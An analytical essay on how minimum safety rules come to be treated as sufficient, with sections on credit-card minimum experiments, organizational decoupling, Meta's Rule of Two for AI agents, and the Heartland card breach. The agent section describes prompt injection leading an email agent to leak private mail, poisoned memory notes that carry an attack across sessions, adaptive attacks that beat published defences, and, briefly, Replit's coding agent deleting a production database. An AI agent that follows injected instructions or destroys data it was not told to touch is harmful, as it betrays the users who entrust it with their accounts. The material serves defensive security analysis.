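# How Minimum Safety Rules Come to Be Treated as Sufficient

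## What changes when a minimum is treated as enough

A minimum safety rule is a short requirement that a product, plant or procedure must meet before the people in charge go ahead. Such rules are used where a full assessment of the danger would take too long or require expertise that few people have. Businesses that handle card payments must meet a written security standard. Surgical teams in many hospitals run through a checklist before the first cut. Meta has published a rule of thumb about which powers an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to act on its own) may hold at the same time. The companies that build the most capable AI models have their own policies on how they test a model for severe risks and how they will respond to the results.

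A minimum safety rule is usually written as a floor, meaning that anything that fails it is unsafe. In organizations where budgets, deadlines or competitors discourage further safety work, the same rule can come to mean that passing is enough to go ahead. The evidence on how often this happens, and whether it does harm, is more mixed than the usual complaints about box-ticking suggest.

### From "unsafe if it fails" to "safe if it passes"

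Most minimum rules are heuristics, short rules of thumb that trade completeness for ease of use. The trade is often a good one, since people use a rule that fits on a card but seldom use a two-hundred-page hazard analysis. However, the rule is short because it leaves things out.

A safety heuristic normally sets a minimum that anything acceptably safe will meet, but meeting it does not show that a thing is safe. In philosophical terms, meeting the minimum is necessary for safety but not sufficient to guarantee it. A safe car must have working brakes, for example, but a car with working brakes may still be unsafe because its tyres are bald.

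A minimum bar means that if a system fails the rule, it is unsafe. This is equivalent to saying that every safe system passes, but it doesn't imply that every system that passes is safe. Making that inference is a fallacy that logicians call denying the antecedent. The bar rules out only one of the four combinations of pass or fail and safe or unsafe, which is a system that fails and is safe, so a system can still pass and be unsafe.

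A pass is some evidence of safety. If a rule catches a good share of unsafe systems, the ones that pass are safer on average than the whole group. How much safer depends on how much the rule catches and on how people respond to it. If a team changes a failing system just enough to pass, most of the danger may remain.

Few people would defend the fallacy if it were stated outright. They fall into it by replacing a hard question with an easier one. Nobody can promise to determine by a given date whether something is safe, but whether it passes can be settled within days. Once a meeting has agreed to ask the easier question, the answer tends to stand in for the harder one, and people start to speak of the rule as if it were safety itself. This is called reification, which means treating a simplified description of a thing as if it were the thing itself.

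A minimum bar becomes a permission slip when people inside an organization use it as the reason to proceed and to stop looking for further risks. This often accompanies reification, which is a mistake in thinking, but either can occur without the other. An engineer may mistakenly believe that a passing system is safe but keep testing it out of habit. A manager may know that the rule covers only some risks and still cite the pass to refuse a request for another month of work.

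### When a rule that works makes things worse

A rule can work exactly as intended and still leave an organization in more danger than before. An example with invented numbers shows how.

Suppose a system carries 20 points of risk a year, half on paths to an accident that a new rule completely blocks and half on other paths. If nothing else changes, the rule cuts the yearly risk to 10 points. Now suppose that once the system passes, its managers cancel an outside review, reduce monitoring, and move the two people who used to ask awkward questions. Those controls had helped keep the risk on the other paths at 10 points. Without them, it rises to 25, which is more than the whole system carried before the rule.

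| Invented example | Paths the rule blocks | Other paths | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rule, other controls kept | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Rule, other controls dropped | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Let *b* be the risk that the rule removes and *w* the risk that withdrawn effort adds. The net change in risk is *w* − *b*, so the rule increases risk when *w* is greater than *b*. In the example, *b* is 10 and *w* is 15, so the organization's risk is 5 points higher than if nobody had written the rule. If the risk from the other paths had risen only to 18, the rule would still have reduced total risk, but by 2 points rather than the 10 that the managers probably believed.

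An organization can only withdraw effort that it was making. A firm that did nothing about safety before the rule therefore has a *w* of zero, and the rule can only make it safer. The risk is to firms that were already careful, so the same rule could improve the worst performers and harm the best.

The pass also has to be the reason the managers cut the monitoring. If they would have cut it anyway because the money had run out, then the budget caused the extra 15 points, and the total without the rule would have been 35. This matters a good deal when interpreting real accidents, where budget cuts and passed inspections often occur together.

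Finally, *b* and *w* differ in how easy they are to see, because someone records the pass but hardly anyone records a review that did not happen.

### Experiments on stated minimums

Economists have tested whether stating a minimum leads individuals to do less than they otherwise would. They have done so in two quite different settings, and in both the early results were stronger than the later ones.

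The first setting is a laboratory game about work. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) paired a "principal", representing an employer, with an "agent", representing an employee. The agent starts with 120 units of experimental money and decides how many to give the principal. The principal receives two units for each one the agent gives up, so a transfer, much like effort on the job, costs the agent less than it benefits the principal. Before the agent chooses, the principal decides whether to set a minimum transfer or leave the agent free to choose any amount.

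If agents cared only about their own money, the principal should always impose the minimum, because an agent free to choose would hand over nothing. Most agents instead handed over less when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal left the choice to them, and most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust. In the terms used above, *b* is the extra units the minimum forced out of selfish agents, and *w* is the generosity lost by imposing it. Kosfeld and Falk found that the overall effect on the principal's earnings did not steadily rise or fall.

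Replications have only partly supported this result. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) reran one version of the game in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, whose subtitle includes "An Unsuccessful Replication Study". In a larger study, *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the versions with a low and a medium minimum four times, with 476 student subjects in all. They largely confirmed that the hidden costs (*w*) exist, but found that they were usually smaller than the benefit of the minimum (*b*). FORRT, a network for reproducible research, lists the outcome as "mixed" in its register of replications, under *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

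Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their subjects the original study's questionnaire, which asks how motivated one would feel in various imagined workplaces. The new subjects answered much as the original ones had, even though they had behaved differently in the game. To find out why, the experimenters ran the game with another 228 people, who were paid a flat fee whatever they chose. This time the hidden costs did outweigh the benefits, so people show resentment of a minimum more readily when doing so costs them no money.

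This game also needs to be applied cautiously because its agents were bothered that a particular person had chosen to control them. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* reports an experiment with a third player, an investor, in which the hidden costs appeared again but were smaller when the control came through impersonal rules. An industry-wide safety standard is highly impersonal, so if employees slacken after their company has met one, hurt feelings are probably not the main cause.

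The second setting is the monthly credit card bill, which lists the least a customer must pay to avoid a late fee. This minimum is a poor guide to what is good for the customer, because the unpaid balance keeps gathering interest. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein suggested in *Nudge* (2008) that people may take the figure as a hint that it is an appropriate amount to pay, which would turn a minimum requirement into permission to pay no more.

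Stewart (2009), in *The Cost of Anchoring on Credit Card Minimum Payments*, surveyed 248 British cardholders. Among those who paid part of their balance, people with higher required minimums paid more, even after Stewart controlled for the size of the debt and excluded everyone who paid exactly the minimum. To test for cause, Stewart then showed 413 people a mock bill for £435.76 and asked what they would pay. The bill either showed a minimum payment of £5.42 or left it out. About 55 percent said they would pay in full in either case. Those who would pay only part offered an average of £99 when they saw the minimum and £175 when they did not.

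Stewart's explanation was anchoring, the tendency of people's judgments to shift towards a number they have seen, even when it is irrelevant. On this explanation, people who see a minimum pay less than they would have without it.

Data from real accounts seemed to show a similar but weaker effect. Keys and Wang (2019), in *Minimum payments and debt paydown in consumer credit cards*, had data on a quarter of the American market for general-purpose cards, and found that 29 percent of accounts regularly paid at or near the minimum. Many of those customers may have been unable to afford more. To distinguish anchoring from lack of cash, they looked at what happened when card companies changed the formula for the minimum. Customers who were already paying a little more than the new minimum had no need to change their payments, so if they did, this suggests that the stated minimum had influenced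 how much they paid. At least 22 percent of the near-minimum payers responded in a way that fits anchoring and that lack of cash alone does not explain.

*Perverse Nudges* (Wang and Keys, 2014), an earlier analysis from the same project, comes closest to the backfire condition. It reported that when card companies raised the minimum payment, by $18 on average, customers with small debts paid a slightly larger share of them, but some customers with balances above $3,000 switched from paying in full to paying only the minimum. The two effects cancelled out. The paper suggests that borrowers may feel in good standing and on track financially as long as they pay the minimum, which resembles reification.

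*Targeting Higher Credit Card Payments* (Guttman-Kenney, 2025) reports an experiment with real bills, in which an American lender hid the minimum payment from some of 6,714 customers in the app where they chose how much to pay. If the minimum had been holding payments down, hiding it should have raised them. In an earlier online experiment with imaginary bills, hiding it raised payments by 12.4 percentage points of the balance. Hiding it in the app had no measurable effect; after six monthly statements, the customers who could not see the minimum were paying 1.3 points less of their balance than the others, a difference well within the range expected from chance.

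The record of their taps on the screen shows why. About 34 percent of customers' first choices were below the minimum when it was displayed, and the share was 19 percentage points higher when it was hidden. Anyone who tried to pay less than the minimum got a warning that revealed it, and many then moved up to the minimum or just above it. For these customers, the minimum was a target that raised their payments. Guttman-Kenney interprets the Keys and Wang results the same way, arguing that customers who pay just above the minimum adjust their payments when it changes because they are aiming for it.

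These customers were an unusual group. Their typical credit limit was around $290 and many had little cash to spare, so the result may not hold for wealthier cardholders. The warning also meant that anyone who tried to pay less than the minimum soon learned what it was. Still, payments did not rise even among customers who had not reached their borrowing limits, and this result differs widely from the online ones. In the laboratory game, too, the harm from a minimum appeared largest when no real money was at stake.

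The best-supported finding is that a minimum gets people to do more if they would otherwise have fallen below it. In 2019 Quebec began raising the legal minimum credit card payment in steps towards 5 percent of the balance. *Evaluating Credit Card Minimum Payment Restrictions* (Allen, Boutros and Guttman-Kenney, 2026) compares the province with the rest of Canada. After five years, required payments were 34 percent higher and the debt that people carried from month to month was 19 percent lower. However, the rate at which borrowers fell behind on payments rose by 15 percent, and lenders cut credit limits by 9 percent, which may account for some of the fall in debt. The policy still worked as a floor, which counts against the claim that minimum rules do more harm than good.

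Attention to the debt may matter more than the size of the minimum payment. The American Marketing Association's *How default minimum payments lead to more credit card debt* (2023) summarizes another study, in which cardholders set up automatic payments of the minimum. They then neglected to make larger payments, as some of them had done before, and the researchers attributed about 8 percent of all the interest ever paid to this neglect. The harm came from losing the monthly occasion to think about the debt. However, an earlier field test that Guttman-Kenney describes hid the option to automate the minimum, and that did not reduce debt either.

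All of these subjects were individuals handling their own money or an experimenter's. A cardholder who pays only the minimum also pays the interest. In a company, one group writes the rule, another checks it, and a third decides what to spend on everything else, and the people an accident would injure may belong to none of these groups. The experiments therefore cannot show that companies withdraw safety work after they pass a test. They do make it hard to argue that stating a minimum reduces effort as a matter of human nature. If organizations do treat a minimum as permission to do no more, the reason must lie largely in how organizations work.

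### Decoupling: rules that organizations display and rules that do their job

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan asked why organizations in the same field come to have the same departments, procedures and job titles on paper, whether or not these help with the work. They argued that much formal structure exists to win legitimacy. Lawmakers, professional bodies and the public expect a serious organization to have certain structures, and an organization that has them finds it easier to get money, staff and trust.

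When the expected structure gets in the way of daily work, an organization would lose legitimacy by dropping it and efficiency by following it to the letter. So the organization keeps the official procedure on display while staff work as the job seems to require, and inspection becomes something of a ceremony in which everybody assumes good faith. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It can happen without anyone lying if the people who could look closely have no strong reason to. According to the theory of auditing, an auditor paid by the audited company may have a reason not to look closely.

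Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this picture had become too narrow. It describes a gap between policy and practice, in which an organization has a rule but does not follow it. They thought a gap between means and ends had become more common and more consequential. In this second case, the organization follows the rule faithfully, at some expense, but the rule does not achieve its purpose.

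The two gaps call for different remedies. An inspector can find a policy–practice gap by comparing the manual with what people do, but this won't reveal a means–ends gap, because practice matches the manual. More inspection may even make matters worse, because rules that are easy to inspect tend to be concrete and uniform, while the dangers of a particular site often aren't.

Means–ends gaps grow where it is hard to see whether an activity produces its result, and it is especially hard to see whether an activity prevents rare accidents. In the invented example, suppose each point is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident in a given year. At 20 points, an organization has an 82 percent chance of going ten years without one. At 25 points, after the rule has backfired, the chance is 78 percent. A manager who looks back on ten years without a serious accident has learned almost nothing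 about which level of risk the organization faced, and will naturally point to the passes.

Bromley and Powell find that when organizations monitor activities of this kind, their internal structure tends to grow more complicated, they tend to keep reforming themselves, and resources often drift away from the core goal. This drift is the *w* of the worked example, reached by different reasoning. It can happen even if no manager says "we passed, so stop", because people who spend their week preparing evidence for the assessor have less time for hazards that the assessor will not ask about.

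Research on organizations has been slow to measure these changes. Most work on corporate social responsibility has examined whether companies carry out what they announce. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for studying how those activities affect society and the environment, which is harder. Safety research similarly tends to measure compliance, understandably, because compliance is easy to count.

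### What to look for in a case

After an accident, one can nearly always find a test that the organization had passed. That alone shows very little, because organizations pass tests all the time and mostly do not have accidents. To tell whether the organization treated passing as enough, the rule was too weak, or the accident was ordinary misfortune, one needs to know three things about each case.

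Many short rules come with a plain statement of their limits, sometimes in the same document that people later cite as proof of safety. If the rule's writers called it a minimum, someone later began treating it as sufficient, and it should be possible to find out where that happened. If they promised that passing meant safety, the fault lies in the rule rather than in how people read it.

Knowing who gained from treating a minimum as enough helps predict where it will happen again. A product manager may have had a launch date to meet, an assessor may have wanted the contract renewed, and a company facing a lawsuit may have needed something to show the court. Such motives don't prove bad faith, since people often sincerely believe what suits them. But a misunderstanding that saves money for the people in charge can last for years, whereas one that costs everybody money tends to get corrected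 fairly soon.

**What work stopped once the organization had passed?** This is the *w*, the hardest of the three to establish. The best evidence is a document that links the two: a memo that cancels a review because the certificate has arrived, or a budget that moves staff off monitoring in the month after an audit. A decline in other safety work at about the same time is weaker evidence, because cost pressure alone might have caused it. Sometimes there is no sign that any work stopped. The organization passed, carried on as before, and had an accident from a cause the rule did not cover. Such a case shows only that the rule was incomplete, as every heuristic is, and whoever wrote it may well have said so on the first page.

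## Meta's Rule of Two for AI agents

An AI agent that manages someone's email has to read messages from strangers, search the owner's private correspondence and send replies. That combination exposes the owner to an attack called prompt injection. A language model receives its instructions and working material as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an email or web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its owner.

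Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection," argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. He advised avoiding the combination altogether because nobody knows how to stop prompt injection every time. Some vendors advertise filters that catch 95 percent of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a better than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

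Meta turned the test into a design rule on October 31, 2025. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that an agent may have:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (delete a file, issue a refund, alter a setting) or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of the three properties. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot restart with an empty context partway through, Meta says the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to supply "another reliable means of validation". Meta presented the rule as a stopgap until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The stated aim was to avoid the attack's "highest impact consequences", not all of them.

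Meta also wrote that following the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically". A filter lowers the odds of a successful attack, whereas an agent with no means of sending email cannot send one, however the attacker words the request. *The Attacker Moves Second*, published three weeks earlier, provides evidence for preferring this approach. In it, 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Attackers who could adjust their attempts beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Participants in a 500-person competition defeated all 12. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison discussed these results alongside Meta's rule and concluded that the rule was the best practical advice available. There is good reason to think that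 the risk the rule removes, *b* in the earlier worked example, is large.

### The email assistant under each permitted pair

Meta illustrated the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot and a spam message designed to make it forward its owner's private mail to an attacker. The developer can block the attack by removing any one of the three properties. Nine days later, Jason Rebholz, who works on AI security at Evoke, examined the same three options in *AI Systems Have Porous Boundaries* (2025) and found a problem with each.

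The developer might give up untrusted input by having Email-Bot read only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam never reaches the model. Rebholz objects that attackers often take over real accounts and write to the victim's contacts, so a message from a friend's address may not come from the friend.

Giving up sensitive access would mean running Email-Bot without the real inbox, for instance in a test environment. An attacker who injected an instruction would then have nothing worth stealing. Rebholz accepts that this works but points out that it limits what the assistant can do, and an email assistant that cannot see its owner's email is of little use.

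The remaining choice is to let Email-Bot read everything but send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Rebholz calls the human check a solid step, but says it moves the burden onto the user, where experience suggests it will fail.

Two of these designs put a control on the third property instead of removing it, so they are only as good as that control. An assistant that reads only friends' emails still takes in text written by other people, and one that waits for approval can still send emails. Meta's other examples work the same way. A travel assistant searches the web and holds the customer's private details, so it has to ask before making a booking or paying a deposit. A coding agent that can change a company's live systems reads only data that the company has filtered by author, because its developers want to run it at scale with few human interventions.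 To apply "no more than two of three", someone has to judge whether a control is strong enough for the property not to count.

### From "safe" to "lower risk"

In the same post, Meta wrote that satisfying the rule is not sufficient protection against other dangers, such as an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or a flood of spam, or against milder results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. Meta said developers should not view the rule as "a finish line for mitigating risk". A design that satisfies it can still fail, for example if a user blindly confirms a warning, so developers need several layers of defence. The rule supplements rather than replaces older principles such as least privilege (giving a program only the access its job requires).

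The diagram gave a different impression. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes the original version, which showed three overlapping circles under the title "Choose Two". Meta had labelled the overlap of any two circles "Safe" and the centre, where all three overlap, "Danger".

Willison praised the rule warmly but objected to the label, because an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. He also noted that the obvious fix, an exception for that combination, would undermine the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

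Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta who co-wrote the rule, replied to the criticism on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. He said "sensitive systems" covered any system that matters to the user's security, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without access to such systems could therefore write and communicate freely, but only somewhere harmless, such as a sealed test environment. But he called the criticism of the label "100% valid". He said the rule was meant as a minimum bar for preventing the worst effects of prompt injection, not as a sufficient level of security, and the word "safe" had not made that clear. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

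This is an unusually clear example of a minimum turning into a guarantee, and no manager under pressure was involved. Meta's own post made the mistake by putting "Safe" labels in its diagram, the part people were most likely to copy into a slide. Readers caught it within about two days and Meta promptly fixed it, but copies of the old diagram stayed in circulation. Conffab's description, dated November 4, still has the labels.

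One commenter in the thread, ArcHound, drew on experience of security discussions and worried about what happens when such a rule reaches management. ArcHound thought the rule was inadequate even as a rule of thumb, and that security staff would now have to argue against an approach that colleagues could defend by citing a research paper. ArcHound wrote that sometimes "one sentence that the leadership likes to hear" is enough to derail a security plan, especially if following it saves money. When another commenter objected that nobody had proposed dropping ordinary security practice, ArcHound agreed that nobody had proposed it yet.

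Willison gave the best short defence of the rule in a separate exchange, when a commenter asked what it added to taint tracking, a technique in which software marks data from untrusted sources and whatever that data affects. He answered that the rule was a step forward purely as a communication tool, to help people understand the problem.

Willison and ArcHound were in a sense describing the same quality. If a rule is simple enough for a busy developer to remember, a busy executive can repeat it too, and the executive is less likely to have read the section on limitations. Neither had evidence about how often that happens. ArcHound's account is one anonymous practitioner's recollection of meetings, and it concerns security rules in general.

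### Deciding what counts

Ayzenberg's clarification answers Willison's objection but makes the rule harder to apply. If sensitive access includes any system where an agent could do serious harm, an agent without that access cannot do serious harm, almost by definition. But the developer still has to find out which systems those are, which takes much of the analysis a short rule was supposed to avoid. A team in a hurry may assume that the systems it hasn't examined aren't sensitive.

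Untrusted input raises a similar problem. Another participant in the Hacker News discussion asked whether a company should trust the data in its own customer database. Willison answered that anything an attacker could fill in is untrusted, including web form entries. The participant replied that, by this test, any customer database that has ever stored an email is untrusted, even though it may be the record the business relies on most. Many ordinary office agents would therefore exceed the limit under a strict reading of "untrusted" but meet it under a lenient one, with no change to their code.

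*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a post on the security blog mbgsec, welcomed the rule but asked whether "change state" included the agent's internal state, such as saved notes. Meta counts properties within a session. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page on Monday, without access to anything sensitive, and saves a note. On Tuesday it opens the note in a session where it can access company files and send messages but reads nothing new from outside. Each session seems to have only two of the properties, but the note brings all three together on Tuesday. A careful developer would treat the note as untrusted input, as taint tracking does, but would have to think of doing so. According to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026), poisoned memory was one of the four methods that research teams used to break AI agents within ten days in July 2026.

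### Chromium's older rule and its reviewers

Meta took the name from a rule in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, dates that rule to 2019. Under Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. An unsafe language is one, such as C++, in which a programmer's mistake can let an attacker corrupt the computer's memory. Code with high privilege can do much of what the computer's user can do.

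Chromium's rule is worded no more cautiously than Meta's. Chromium's developers write that they follow it "to make sure it's safe enough" to handle material from the internet, which is closer to promising that the rule is sufficient than anything in Meta's corrected version. If careful phrasing were the main protection against misuse, Chromium's rule would be riskier than Meta's.

Chromium, however, has a security team that reviews new code and features and "will generally not approve" anything that combines all three properties, so developers don't decide alone whether their features pass. Chromium acknowledges elsewhere that insisting on the rule has kept developers from shipping features. Since the rule regularly stops people from doing what they want, it doesn't serve only to give them permission.

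The team has also settled many of the definitions in advance. It counts an input as trustworthy only if cryptographic proof shows that it came from a business the project can trust, which is a much stricter standard than "close friends". Some exceptions name individual pieces of software, such as RE2, a library that searches text for patterns, which the team trusts to handle hostile material. It still warns that the text RE2 finds is not necessarily safe and needs "additional security judgment". The team also admits to existing violations. On Windows, the part of the browser that handles network traffic is written in C++, takes in plenty of untrustworthy data and by default runs without a sandbox, an enclosure that limits the damage a compromised program can do. The team's first priority is to avoid new violations while it works through the old ones.

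Meta's post leaves more to the developer, who picks the design that best suits the users. The rule does not require a reviewer, though some companies that adopt it have probably appointed one. Without a reviewer, the person who decides whether customer records are "untrustworthy" may be the person whose launch depends on the answer.

The comparison has limits. Chromium's rule has a narrower target, and Chromium's developers knew roughly how much of the danger it covered. As of March 2019, all but about 5 of 130 publicly known critical bugs clearly involved memory corruption. Nobody has a comparable count for AI agents, so a pass under Meta's rule is harder to interpret. A reviewer who rejects code with all three properties may also still approve code with two without much scrutiny. Review makes it harder to pass by stretching a definition, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep looking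 for other risks after a pass.

### How vendors passed the rule on

Companies that sell tools for building or protecting agents soon began explaining Meta's rule to their customers. Some kept the warning that the rule was a minimum, but at least one promised much more.

*Meta's Rule of Two* is a video guide from Xano for developers who build agents on Xano's platform. Its full title calls the rule "The Simple Fix for Prompt Injection", and its summary offers to show how to "eliminate the vulnerability". The presenter's email agent sent a reply automatically whenever an AI scoring system gave the draft a confidence score above 98 percent. In a test, a malicious email led the agent to draft a reply that leaked other messages, and the draft scored 100 percent. The presenter then removed the agent's ability to send email and had it queue drafts for a person to approve.

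That repair is sensible and uses the rule correctly, but it did not fix prompt injection. When the presenter repeated the test, the agent again wrote the harmful draft and the scoring system again gave it full marks. The draft now sat in the queue, so the customer's protection depended on whoever read it. Xano's guide also tells developers to audit their agents regularly, so the overstatement is mostly in how the guide is presented. Unfortunately, someone deciding whether to pay for further security work is likely to see that presentation.

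By contrast, Oso's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025, updated January 2026) calls the rule a "security minimum". Oso says the rule is not sufficient and lists other measures, such as encryption, limits on users' access and regular audits. It adds that an agent can do damage with no attacker present, as when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database.

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, a 2026 article by Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos, goes further in that direction. It restates the rule in one sentence, then recommends seven more measures, including keeping passwords out of the agent's reach and monitoring its network traffic. McKerchar doubts that many useful agents can stay within two properties, because customers want an agent that can read their data, understand the outside world and act. Pilot projects have failed because the agents were too constrained to be useful.

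The difference in tone may be partly due to what each company sells. Oso sells access-control software and Sophos sells security products, so both benefit if customers believe that the rule leaves work to be done. Xano sells a platform for building agents, and its customers will build more of them if security looks easy. Three vendors are too few to establish a pattern, and each may well believe what it wrote, but the vendors that kept the caveat were the ones whose business it helped. Promotional writing can leave out even more of a rule. In 2026 The Neuron's newsletter *meta bought a social network run by bots* advertised an internal "Rule of Two" at the chipmaker NVIDIA as a security rule that "could save your company".

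### Whether anyone relies on the rule alone

ArcHound feared that companies would adopt Meta's rule and then drop other protections because their agents passed, but no published survey or incident report appears to show a company doing this.

Cost pressure can weaken the rule more easily through its exception for supervised agents, which lets a company give an agent all three properties as long as a person approves its actions. Suppose an agent produces 400 drafts a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, which takes three hours and 20 minutes. If the company allows only one hour, the reviewer has nine seconds per draft. The company still satisfies the letter of the rule, but most of the protection has probably gone. McKerchar warns that people rubber-stamp approvals when they are asked for them too often. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion said that rubber-stamping amounts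 to giving the agent the third property "with extra steps".

Developers are looking for ways to need fewer approvals. Meta expected human checks to be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background, and said it would research whether other AI systems could supervise them instead. Willison noted in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that in 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for several of its subscription plans. In this mode, its coding agent Claude Code stops less often to ask for permission. Whether such automated checks count as "another reliable means of validation" depends on how well they withstand attackers who adapt, which is the problem that led Meta to write the rule.

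Meta went beyond its own rule when it built Muse, which is some evidence against the fear that the rule will be treated as sufficient. Other firms may have acted differently. Muse, which Meta launched on September 8, 2026, is a personal agent that can work with its owner's email and calendar while running unattended. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a system whose designers assumed that the agent might be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated compartment, has no access to real passwords, and reaches the outside world only through a checkpoint it cannot override. Meta also offers outsiders up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. Muse needs all three of the rule's properties to do its job, so its safety depends on these controls rather than on a limit of two.

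Less than three weeks after the launch, The News International's *Meta bolsters Muse safety warnings following security vulnerability disclosure* (2026) reported that an outside researcher had found a flaw that put users' sensitive data at risk despite those layers, and that Meta was adding clearer warnings. Nothing connects the flaw to the Rule of Two, but Meta's response relies partly on users reading warnings, a layer whose weakness Meta had pointed out the year before.

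The rule dates only from the end of October 2025, and McKerchar wrote in 2026 that the best-known prompt injections were still mostly research demonstrations and that no company had yet suffered a widely understood, large-scale disaster from one. So there have been few accidents in which investigators could have discovered misplaced reliance on the rule. The rule is also voluntary and comes with no certificate, so if a company cut its security work after its agents passed, there would probably be no dated document showing that they had passed before the cut.

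## Payment-card certificates and the breaches at Heartland and Target

Unlike Meta's rule, the payment-card industry's security standard comes with a certificate, which makes it possible to compare the date a company passed with what happened next. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS, applies to every business that accepts card payments or processes them for others. Visa released the first version in December 2004. In 2006 Visa, MasterCard, American Express, Discover and JCB founded the PCI Security Standards Council, which has maintained the standard since.

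PCI DSS is far too long to be a heuristic. Version 3.2.1, which applied from 2019 to March 2024, filled 139 pages. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) counts 252 detailed requirements within the version's 12 main ones, and 417 test procedures that assessors use to check them. Among other things, a company has to put firewalls around its card data, replace default passwords, encrypt card numbers sent over public networks, install security patches, keep logs and test its defences regularly. Verizon, whose consultants carry out such assessments, describes all this as a minimum baseline.

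An assessment of those 252 requirements still produces a one-word result, "compliant", which is as easy to put in an annual report as a rule of thumb. Few of the people who rely on that result will have read the requirements, so a long rule can also come to be treated as permission to go ahead.

The Council approves the firms that assess companies. Cheney's *Heartland Payment Systems* (2010) put their number at about 100, with 1,500 individual assessors. The company being assessed pays the assessor, as in ordinary auditing. A company that passes can go on handling cards, and Visa publishes a list of the service providers that have passed. According to LexisNexis' *Payment Card Industry Regulations Unknown and Misunderstood, Risks of Non-Compliance Abound* (2013), a merchant that doesn't comply risks fines, blacklisting and the loss of its card contract. After a breach, it may also face charges,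 called "assessments", that reimburse banks for fraud and for replacing cards.

Forrester's *Beyond the Heartland Incident* argued that price competition discourages firms from doing more than the standard asks. Merchants choose the cheapest compliant payment processor, and shoppers don't choose the processor at all, so a processor gains little from more security than the audit requires. By contrast, Robert Carr, the chief executive of Heartland Payment Systems, called PCI compliance a minimum standard and said that most companies regularly do much more.

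### Heartland: certified with intruders already inside

Heartland passes card transactions from merchants to the card networks. At the time of its breach, it handled about 4.2 billion transactions a year for more than 250,000 businesses. Carr described the breach in August 2009 at a Philadelphia Federal Reserve workshop that Cheney recorded. The attackers got in through a web form. Its code was about eight years old and had a flaw that allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands where the form expects ordinary text and the system carries them out. Heartland's yearly internal and external audits had all missed the flaw.

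Intruders used the flaw in 2007. In *In re Heartland Payment Systems, Inc. Securities Litigation*, federal judge Thompson dated the attack to December 26, while Heartland's insurers later dated it to July 24. Thompson was ruling on whether a shareholders' lawsuit could proceed and so had to accept the shareholders' allegations as true. They alleged that Heartland's technical staff noticed the attack, which hit a payroll application, and spent much of January 2008 "putting out fires". Heartland took steps to prevent more such attacks, but a former senior developer said it should have built a new server with a clean copy of the operating system. The intruders had left hidden software behind and spent almost six months working their way from the corporate network into the separate network that processed payments.

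Trustwave, Heartland's assessor, certified the company as compliant in April 2008, while the intrusion was under way. According to the insurers' complaint, as reported in Dark Reading's *Insurers Sue Trustwave for $30M Over '08 Heartland Data Breach*, the intruders planted malicious software on May 14. The software copied card details passing through Heartland's system.

The industry had a public warning early in 2008, when the grocery chain Hannaford Brothers disclosed a theft of card data in transit. Carr thought the industry should have understood the technique within a few weeks. In October 2008, Visa warned Heartland directly about suspicious account activity, according to a law professor's summary of a lawsuit by the banks (Tushnet, 2011). Heartland did not find the malicious software until January 2009, after the thieves had taken about 130 million card numbers.

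Heartland's shares fell from more than $15 to $5.34 in five weeks. Visa took the company off its list of compliant providers and, as Electronic Payments International reported, let it keep operating under strict conditions. By May 4 it was back on the list. Heartland later agreed to pay banks that had issued Visa cards up to $60 million, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*. Its total costs reportedly reached $148 million.

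Thompson dismissed the suit by shareholders, who had argued that Heartland misled investors by claiming to place significant emphasis on security. Thompson said that a company can take security seriously and still be breached, and noted how much Heartland had spent on security in late 2007.

The consequences for Trustwave came later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trustwave Sued by Insurers Following Heartland Breach* reported that Visa's investigation had found eight violations of the standard despite Trustwave's clean reports, and that Visa told Heartland to stop using Trustwave for these assessments. Two insurers that had paid Heartland $30 million then sued Trustwave to recover the money. In a statement carried by MSSP Alert's *Trustwave Says Security Breach Lawsuit Is Without Merit*, Trustwave answered that an assessment "in no way guarantees" against a breach, and that its contract had made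 this clear. Judge Wallace's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* records that the dispute was still in court in 2024, when Trustwave asked for judgment on all the remaining issues.

### Target: working alarms and no response

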